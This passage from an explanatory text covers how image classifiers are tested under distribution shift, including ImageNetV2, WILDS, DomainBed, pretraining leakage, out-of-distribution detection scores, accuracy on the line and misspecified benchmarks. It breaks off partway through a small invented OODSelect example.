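The new source that differs least from the original is a fresh collection made by the same method. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The original team had searched the photo site Flickr for each class and asked crowd workers which of the results showed it. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues gathered Flickr photographs from a similar period, showed each one to at least ten workers with the original instructions, and chose ten per class with selection frequencies similar to those of the original images. Their dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

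Models from the decade up to 2018 lost roughly 11 to 14 points on it. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about a point, so chance can't explain the drop. Years of tuning on the old test images might have inflated the old scores, but then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. (The models also kept almost the same order, a case of accuracy on the line.)

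Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were harder, and built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates to check.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them.

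The matching itself turned out to be biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ten workers give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates had not. A candidate that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same result to be a poor image that scored high by chance. In their simplified model, the true frequencies in the unfiltered pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With n workers per image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, that share is 10/14, or 71%.

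When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both sets to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Models fail on the harder photographs, but most of the drop comes from the choice of photographs and would probably also appear with equally ambiguous ones from the original collection.

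### WILDS: splits from real deployments

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the held-out data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. The table lists six of them, with the scores of the first ERM models, which are now outdated.

| Dataset | Examples | Held out | Measure | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
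| iWildCam: animal species | 203,029 | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumours | 455,954 | A hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1: treated cells | 125,510 | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads | 6,515 | Countries | Mean over imaging sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW: land use | 523,846 | Later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
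| Amazon: star ratings | 539,502 | Reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9% (average) | 53.8% |

Macro F1 averages the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

More recent scores are somewhat higher. In 2025, Li, Kumar and Pathak measured 78.3% for ERM on Camelyon17, eight points above the figure here, but accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between the original runs. On FMoW, the retrained CLIP model from the four-network comparison described earlier reached 38% on later images from Africa.

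Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large accuracy drops for WILDS, so a WILDS score is not an estimate of how much a typical new source lowers accuracy. They left out real shifts that they examined and found to cause no appreciable drop, including product reviews from new categories and driving scenes from new locations.

The size of a drop also depends on which in-distribution score is used as the baseline. Suppose a wheat detector trained in Europe scores 80% on other European fields and 60% in North America. Wheat may grow more densely in the North American fields, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. If a detector trained on both continents scores 68% in North America, only 8 of the 20 points are due to the missing training data, and the other 12 reflect harder images. Koh and colleagues recommend this second comparison, which tests both models on the same images, and use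 it for RxRx1, GlobalWheat and FMoW. It needs labelled data from the new source, and it can understate the effect of the shift because one model has to fit both continents.

The iWildCam comparison uses different images instead. Its cameras were split at random, so the training and test cameras should be about equally hard. The Amazon comparison, which gives the 18-point gap, is the least direct because it subtracts a low percentile from an average. If accuracy varied between reviewers, that gap would be large even if new reviewers were no harder than old ones.

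### DomainBed: one domain out at a time

With only four or six domains, the result of a single fixed split depends heavily on which domain the tester held out. DomainBed, introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tests on each domain in turn and averages the accuracies. For a dataset with four domains, it trains on three and tests on the fourth each time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks, mainly to compare training algorithms.

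The next table covers five of DomainBed's seven datasets, leaving out the two that are altered versions of the MNIST handwritten digits. The ERM figures come from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, and are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the usual starting point around 2020. The newer figures come from Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. CLIPood, the best single method in their comparison, retrains a CLIP model while keeping it close to the original. The last column gives the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on examples from every domain, including the test domain.

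| Dataset | Images | Domains | ERM, ResNet-50 | CLIPood | Trained on all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| VLCS | 10,729 | Four older photo collections | 77.5% | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | Art, clip art, product shots, photos | 66.5% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | Four wildlife-camera locations | 48.1% | 58.5% | 92.4% |
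| DomainNet | 586,575 | Six image styles | 40.9% | 63.6% | 70.4% |

Changes of style now reduce accuracy only slightly on PACS and OfficeHome, but new camera locations still reduce it by 34 points, even though the photographs show the same ten classes of animal in every location.

### Mean, worst domain and low percentile

The mean over domains gives each domain equal weight, however many images it has. The mean and the worst domain's accuracy can rank two models differently, as these results on VLCS show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM networks with a method that Albuquerque and colleagues published in 2019.

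| Held-out collection | Albuquerque and colleagues | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| LabelMe | 67.6% | 63.3% |
| SUN09 | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Mean | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Worst | 67.6% | 63.3% |

ERM is more accurate on three collections and on average, but its accuracy on its worst collection is 4.3 points lower. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) considers worst-domain accuracy arguably the more meaningful measure, because a model meant to work anywhere may be used in that domain.

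Four collections are too few to establish either ranking. ERM's lead over the other method is 2.1, −4.3, 2.8 and 5.3 points on the four collections. These differences have a mean of 1.5 points and a standard error of about 2.0, so a fifth collection could easily reverse the order of the means. More images from the same four collections would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

The FMoW score is the lowest accuracy among five regions. In one example from Koh and colleagues, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so the score is 32.8%. The minimum is fairly stable because the regions are few and large.

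The lowest accuracy among thousands of reviewers would mostly reflect bad luck. WILDS therefore uses the 10th percentile for the Amazon data. A tenth of reviewers have an accuracy at or below 53.8%. The percentile is less sensitive to one odd reviewer, but sampling error still lowers it. If the model's true accuracy were 72% for everyone and each reviewer supplied 50 reviews, the standard error per reviewer would be 6.3 points and the 10th percentile would be near 64%. The percentile also doesn't measure how low accuracy is for the reviewers below it. Accuracy for the worst twentieth of reviewers could fall from 50% to zero without changing the score, whereas the average over the worst tenth, a form of CVaR, would fall by about 25 points.

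### Test data that leaks into training

A held-out hospital is not a fully new source if some of its patients also appear in the training set. Grouping all records of one patient, and all near-copies of one image, before splitting the data prevents this overlap. The usual version of Rotated MNIST has this overlap because it rotates the same 1,000 digits to six angles and treats each angle as a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each angle its own digits instead. Overlap between the training and held-out domains makes the drop in accuracy on new sources look too small, while overlap between the training set and the in-distribution test set makes it look too large.

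Pretraining makes leaks harder to rule out, because most models start from a network already trained on ImageNet or web images, and the tester has to consider that data too. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels. Retraining only the last layer relies heavily on what the network learned in pretraining, while retraining all layers makes more use of the new training domains. When the test domain was Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, retraining the last layer gave 77.2% accuracy and retraining all layers gave 73.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet, retraining the last layer gave 45.9% and retraining all layers gave 77.1%. So for photographs, much of the "out-of-distribution" accuracy came from ImageNet rather than the training domains.

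Another explanation for that result is that full retraining can damage good general features, in which case the last-layer method would score higher even if the test images did not resemble ImageNet. Yu and colleagues cite this theory. Their other evidence is that the last-layer method's advantage disappeared when the network had learned from ImageNet's images without the labels. On OfficeHome, one such network, MoCo-v2, scored 43.4% with only the last layer retrained and 57.3% with full retraining.

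They recommend comparing training methods using either pretraining without labels or no pretraining. Under their revised rules, RSC rose from seventh to second of ten methods, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. The new rules also changed the number of test domains and the hyperparameter search, so pretraining may not explain all of the changes in rank. A company that wants to know how its product will perform should still test with the pretraining it will use.

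Web-scale pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies of test images from other images in the same style. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, around 11 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

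Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise renditions, used it to assemble a set of 57 million ordinary photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch on only that set. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with renditions.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
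| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

More than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on training on renditions. The models tested are much smaller than current ones, but the relative drop in accuracy stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

Finding a similar image in the pretraining data is nevertheless a poor predictor of whether a model will classify a particular test image correctly. Teterwak and colleagues found that a much better predictor was how closely the original CLIP model's representation of the image matched its representation of the correct label. They discarded the DomainBed images with the lowest match scores, many of which were mislabeled, and divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched groups. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and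 57.1% on the poorly matched ones.

Part of that difference arises because the poorly matched images are harder, since the model trained on all domains also fell, from 91.0% to 75.8%. The gap between the two models is more informative, at 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 on poorly matched ones. Much of both gaps comes from Terra Incognita, and without that dataset they are 0.4 and 7.6 points. A model that has never trained on the test domain therefore does almost as well as one that has, but only on images that CLIP already matched well.

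*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes from such leaks that tests of pretrained models should be more challenging. But harder images may also have been in the pretraining data. Leaks are less likely with data that never appeared on the web, such as a hospital's own scans, or data recorded after the pretraining set was complete.

### Too few test domains

Camelyon17 has one test hospital, so the score describes only that hospital, however many slides it supplies. A second hospital with different stains could give a very different score. A single test domain is also easier to overfit than several. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it contradictory to benchmark on an "unseen" domain, because researchers who adjust their method after seeing the score are then using that domain.

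Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a developer could gain by using the test data to choose hyperparameters. For three domains of NICO++ (autumn, rock and dim light), choosing the best settings separately for each domain raised average accuracy by 0.49 points over choosing them without the test data. When the same settings had to be used for all three domains, the gain was 0.10 points. For three domains of DomainNet, the gain shrank less, from 0.82 to 0.53 points. Testing on several domains therefore limits this kind of overfitting but does not prevent it. It also shows how much accuracy varies from one new source to another.

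### Labels that differ between sources

A model can also lose accuracy because a new source labels the same input differently. If radiologists at the new hospital use a lower threshold for calling a heart enlarged than those who labelled the training data, and 5% of patients fall between the two thresholds, a model that has learned the old rule perfectly will score 95% at the new hospital, and more training images from the old hospital won't raise that score.

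Amazon reviewers in WILDS apply different standards when they give stars. One gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", while another gave four to a product whose only fault was a slight tilt. A reviewer with unusual standards lowers the 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers even if the model reads every review correctly. In Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's altered digit sets, the relation between image and label changes by design from one domain to the next. To test whether a drop in accuracy on real data comes from inconsistent labels or from the model's errors on new images, one panel of experts can relabel a sample from both sources by a single rule. If the drop disappears under the common labels, the sources disagree about the labels and the model has not failed on the new images.

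### Inputs of unknown class

For an input of unknown class, such as a boat shown to the bird classifier, accuracy is undefined, so testers score a detector instead. Here the detector's score S(x) is higher for inputs that look familiar, and the detector accepts an input if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. A common rule sets λ so that the detector accepts 95% of inputs from known classes. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of unknown inputs that it then accepts by mistake:

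FPR95 = P(S(x) ≥ λ | unknown class), where P(S(x) ≥ λ | known class) = 0.95.

A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 95%. FPR95 does not measure how often an alarm is correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown and a detector's FPR95 is 60%. It flags 40 of the unknown inputs and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so only about 7.5% of its alarms are correct.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured FPR95 on Waterbirds. Their unknown inputs were scenes of land and water from Places, the collection that supplied the dataset's backgrounds. FPR95 was 59.9% when half the waterbirds in training were on water and 74.4% when 90% were. The standard deviation between runs was about 12 points, so the size of that rise is uncertain. The mechanism is clearer, because the classifier labelled 93.9% of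 the unknown pictures with water backgrounds as waterbirds. Reliance on the background lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land, and it also makes the classifier mistake an empty lake for a waterbird.

The choice of unknown inputs matters at least as much as the choice of detector. With 70% of waterbirds on water, a method that measures distances between the network's features had an FPR95 of 0.8% on unrelated images, such as house numbers, but 69.4% on the land and water scenes. Ming and colleagues recommend testing on both kinds of images. Reporting only the result on unrelated images could make the detector seem reliable even though it misses most of the land and water scenes.

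### Scoring errors and outliers together

A user who gets a wrong answer doesn't much care whether the input came from an unknown category or from a known one that the model misclassified. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring both kinds of failure together. The proposed system gives each input two scores, one for how familiar it looks and one for how likely the predicted label is to be right, and accepts the prediction only if both exceed their thresholds. Accepting a correct prediction on a known input counts as a success, while accepting a wrong prediction or any unknown input counts as an error.

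Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of known inputs. DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring") is the highest harmonic mean of the two over all pairs of thresholds:

DS-F1 = max 2 × successes / (accepted inputs + known inputs).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 known and 500 unknown inputs. At the best thresholds, the system accepts 700 correct predictions, 60 wrong ones and 140 unknown inputs. Precision is 700 / 900 = 77.8%, recall is 70%, and DS-F1 is 1,400 / 1,900 = 73.7%. With twice as many unknown inputs of the same kind, the same thresholds would give a DS-F1 of 68.6%, so DS-F1 values are comparable only between test sets with the same mix of known and unknown inputs.

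A companion score, DS-AURC, measures performance across all thresholds. Coverage is the share of known inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are errors. In the example, coverage is 76% and risk is 200 / 900 = 22.2%. DS-AURC is the area under the curve of the lowest achievable risk at each level of coverage, so a lower score is better.

The joint scores can rank training methods when separate scores disagree. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. Networks trained with CutMix were slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unknown, but worse at giving their mistakes low confidence. Ordinary training did better on both joint scores.

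They also report that two scores consistently do better than one. The definition partly guarantees this, because a system with two thresholds can always set one so low that it has no effect. The gains were often small. On unknown images similar to CIFAR-100, the best second score raised DS-F1 from 67.4% to 67.7%.

DS-F1 also overestimates performance because it uses thresholds tuned on the test set. In one experiment, the researchers set the thresholds on validation data with one kind of unknown image and then tested on another. The two-score system reached 26.0%, compared with 31.9% when they tuned the thresholds on the test set. With validation thresholds, the better of the two single scores reached 24.9%. The 26.0% figure is more realistic than 31.9% because an operator has to set thresholds before knowing which unknown inputs will arrive.

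## Whether out-of-distribution accuracy tells more than ordinary accuracy

When researchers plot many models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy, the points tend to fall near a line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A model's accuracy on data from a new hospital or camera can therefore often be roughly predicted from its ordinary test score. If the pattern always held, developers could choose the model with the best ordinary score and skip collecting and labelling new data, which is expensive. Studies since 2023 have found real datasets where it fails. According to one of them, the pattern can hold for a whole test set even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse on most of its images.

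### How closely the points follow the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from a new source against its accuracy on held-out data from its training source.

Both axes of their plots use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 97.7% is about 2, so the transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a small gain removes a large share of the errors. The line is then

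Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset.

The two networks described earlier give a rough version of the line for ImageNetV2. One fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and the other from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the line through them has a slope of 0.94 and an offset of −0.305. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.706, so its predicted probit on ImageNetV2 is 0.94 × 0.706 − 0.305 = 0.359, which corresponds to 64% accuracy.

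The next table shows how well such lines fit. R² is the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a fresh collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
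| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training set altered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models, but they stayed on the line relating ordinary accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of these distribution shifts, the line predicts the out-of-distribution accuracy of any model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) to within one percentage point.

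A high R² partly reflects the wide range of models. With an R² of 0.984, the typical distance from the line is √(1 − 0.984), or 13%, of the standard deviation in accuracy across models. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical distance would be about 1.3 points. The line could then distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not two models half a point apart.

Some distribution shifts were clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44.

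### A theory of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line appears. There are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs with label y follow a normal distribution with mean μy and the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

so the probit of its accuracy is the strength of the signal along θ divided by the noise. Now let the shift change the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise to γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

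(α/γ) × (old probit) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near a line with slope α/γ. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a given classifier has at least a 95% chance of lying within 0.005 of the line.

The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifier. If a shift reverses a cue the classifiers learned in training, Δ points against θ and the last term becomes large and negative, especially for the classifiers that rely most on the cue. One would therefore expect the line when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, but not when a spurious correlation breaks down.

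The theory also predicts that ordinary accuracy will track out-of-distribution accuracy less closely when the shape of the noise changes. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing Gaussian noise that was equally strong in every direction with noise that had the same covariance as the photographs. The R² between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the noisy images rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

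### Effective robustness

If more accurate models do better on new data anyway, a gain in out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't show that a training method has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy).

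Here β is the curve fitted to standard models, which are trained without any special method for robustness. Suppose a model has 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts 64% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is 6 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose the developer made this model by applying a new training method to a network that scored 85% on ImageNet and 74.8% on ImageNetV2. The method would then have lowered accuracy on both datasets. Taori and colleagues call the change in out-of-distribution accuracy relative robustness, which here is 70 − 74.8 = −4.8 points, and ask for both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

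Miller and colleagues themselves point out that a network can gain effective robustness by guessing. Suppose a network on the fitted line, with 90% accuracy on ImageNet and 81.6% on ImageNetV2, answers at random for a fifth of its inputs. With 1,000 classes, random answers are almost never right, so the two accuracies fall to 72.0% and 65.3%. At 72.0% on ImageNet, the line gives 59.6% on ImageNetV2, so the network now has an effective robustness of 5.7 points. Random answers lower both accuracies in proportion, along a straight path on linear axes, whereas the fitted line is curved on those axes.

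Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that few were much more accurate under distribution shift than expected from their ordinary accuracy. Most methods designed for robustness gave no robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to synthetic corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. The main exception was training on more varied data. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above its expected accuracy, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above theirs, but one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks averaged 6.7 points above their expected accuracy, but they were still an average of 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary networks.

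Effective robustness also depends on pretraining. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet moved satellite-image models along the existing line but put wildlife-camera models on a different one. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not much with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. A model's effective robustness can therefore change when the tester adds pretrained models to the baseline.

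### The case for improving ordinary accuracy

There is a good case for concentrating on ordinary accuracy. The linear relationship between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy holds for shifts that nobody designed, such as later satellite images, and often for a whole family of shifts at once. A developer rarely knows which new source the model will meet, so a score that predicts performance on many of them is more useful than a direct measurement on one. In-distribution data are also plentiful, which makes small differences between models easier to detect. According to Miller and colleagues, a wide range of robustness methods had failed to beat ERM on ImageNetV2, on FMoW and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in varied scenes. Wenzel and colleagues advised in 2022 that anyone who wants a more robust model should focus on reducing its in-distribution error.

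Miller and colleagues do not go this far. They say that if the line holds for the shifts in question, choosing the best model on new data reduces to choosing the best one on the original data, but they also say that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy.

Even when out-of-distribution accuracy is a perfect linear function of in-distribution accuracy, the in-distribution scores alone give only the order of the models. A hospital usually needs to know whether a model will be right 90% or 70% of the time on its own scans. Working that out from the in-distribution score requires the slope and offset of the line, which come from measuring some models on labelled data from the new source. So out-of-distribution tests are needed to find out how accurate a model is on new data, and the dispute is mainly about whether they are also needed to compare models.

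### Inverse correlations

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed cases where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, because those studies tested models that were too similar. Different architectures often learn the same features, so a study can include dozens of architectures and still cover only a small part of the features that models could learn.

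They started from ten DenseNet networks for Camelyon17, which differed only in their random seeds. For each network, they kept all layers fixed except the last and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. That gave 1,000 ERM models. They then trained further last layers in batches of 24, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(x)·∇gⱼ(x).

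The gradient ∇gᵢ(x) shows which features classifier i is most sensitive to on image x. The product is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so the penalty pushes the 24 classifiers to use different features.

In separate plots for each original network, accuracy on the new hospital usually rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell as the classifier fitted the original hospitals more closely. The ERM models alone showed the decline over a narrow range, and the diverse models extended it. When Teney and colleagues plotted only ERM models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same band.

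They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One dataset involved sorting abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, with test papers from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy as the out-of-distribution score.

The Waterbirds result is unsurprising, since the dataset's creators designed it to produce this conflict. The Camelyon17 result is stronger evidence because its shift is real, but ordinary training would not produce many of the models on the declining part of the curve. The result also doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. Teney and colleagues note that the leading methods on Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat the best models in their study on both scores. They say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are, but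 their results refute the claim that real data never produce them.

They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, such as ImageNetV2, accuracy on the new data rises with in-distribution accuracy. Under larger shifts, models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ widely on the new data, or the correlation turns negative. Under the most severe shifts, such as training on infographics and testing on quick sketches, every model does badly on the new data, regardless of its in-distribution accuracy.

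### Wrong labels that reverse the line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one set of conditions that can produce a negative correlation between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy: the training data contain wrong labels, the model fits all of them, and the input has many features irrelevant to the task.

To fit a wrongly labelled image, a network has to use irrelevant details that single out that image, because the features that define the class point to the right label. Each detail has a small effect on how the network classifies other images from the same source, so in-distribution accuracy hardly suffers. A new source may change many of these details at once, and the small effects then add up to a larger drop in accuracy.

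The researchers prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier gives each of k irrelevant features a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score. With k = 100, the score falls by an average of 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, so an example with a score of 1 ends up near −1, on the wrong side of the boundary. If no correctly classified example of the class scored above 1 and the random part of each feature's shift has a standard deviation of 0.5, then by their theorem the chance of an error is at least 86%. With 200 features, it is at least 99.98%.

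Researchers trained networks on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest and colour is a spurious cue. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label.

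| Training on the satellite images | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Many wrong labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Many wrong labels, not all fitted | Positive but weaker |

The last row includes networks that stopped training early or had stronger regularisation.

These experiments are extreme: the researchers corrupted the satellite labels with a probability of 0.5, whereas the audit of scanned documents described earlier found wrong or unclear labels on 10.5% of them. The networks in the 2021 study presumably also learned from some wrong labels, and most still followed the line. A developer has more reason to worry if the training labels come from an automatic process and the network reaches 100% training accuracy.

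In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy but worsened out-of-distribution accuracy. The share of wrong labels was fixed, so a larger training set contained more wrong labels in total, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them. The effect of more data depends on the setting. In a different test on Colored MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ERM with a model that sees only grey images and so can't use colour. ERM's out-of-distribution accuracy was 13 points lower than the grey-image model's with 500 training images, but only 3 points lower with 2,000.

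### Whether a benchmark can reveal a spurious feature

Out-of-distribution accuracy may rise in a line with ordinary accuracy because the models do not depend on spurious features, or because the new data leave those features intact. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in simple terms. The new data must reverse the spurious correlation or make its signal much weaker relative to the noise.

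An invented example shows why a slightly weaker correlation isn't enough. One classifier uses only the bird and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The other uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

| Share of test images with a matching background | Bird classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 85% | 95% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
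| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% |

On a test set where 90% of the backgrounds match, the background classifier loses accuracy but still scores higher than the other classifier. A tester would see that the model with higher ordinary accuracy also does better on new data, and might conclude that its use of the background was harmless. The order reverses only when fewer than 85% of the backgrounds match.

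Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but includes no shift that makes those correlations harmful. They audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. By their theorem, those datasets can't test robustness to spurious correlations. This would also explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them, since discouraging a model from using spurious features doesn't help when those features still predict the label.

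The theorem implies that a benchmark with a line fails the conditions, but a benchmark without one may fail them too. On Camelyon17, for example, Miller and colleagues suspected that some of the scatter came from near-identical images taken from the same slide, which reduce the effective size of the test set. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on what it is used for. FMoW is a poor test of whether a network relies on spurious features, but a good test of how well it will classify next year's satellite images, because its shift is a real example of the one the network will face.

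Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for better test data in natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change the usual associations in the data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work, adds that researchers should be wary of averaging results over datasets, since the average can hide the few that test for spurious features.

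Ordinary validation accuracy can be high even when a model performs poorly on test data. *SpurBreast* (2025) presents training sets of breast MRI scans in which a known feature was correlated with the label. When that feature was the scanner's magnetic field strength or the vertical alignment of the image, validation accuracy reached nearly 100% within a few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed at around 50%. When the spurious correlation was with ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%.

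### OODSelect step by step

If most benchmarks show a line because they mix easy and revealing images, it should be possible to find the revealing ones. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called OODSelect. It looks for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse, whereas most of the group-discovery methods described earlier look for groups on which one model has low accuracy.

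A small invented case shows what it is looking for. Three models take a test of ten images from a new source.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | All ten images | Images 1–7 | Images 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5 right | 2 right | 3 right |
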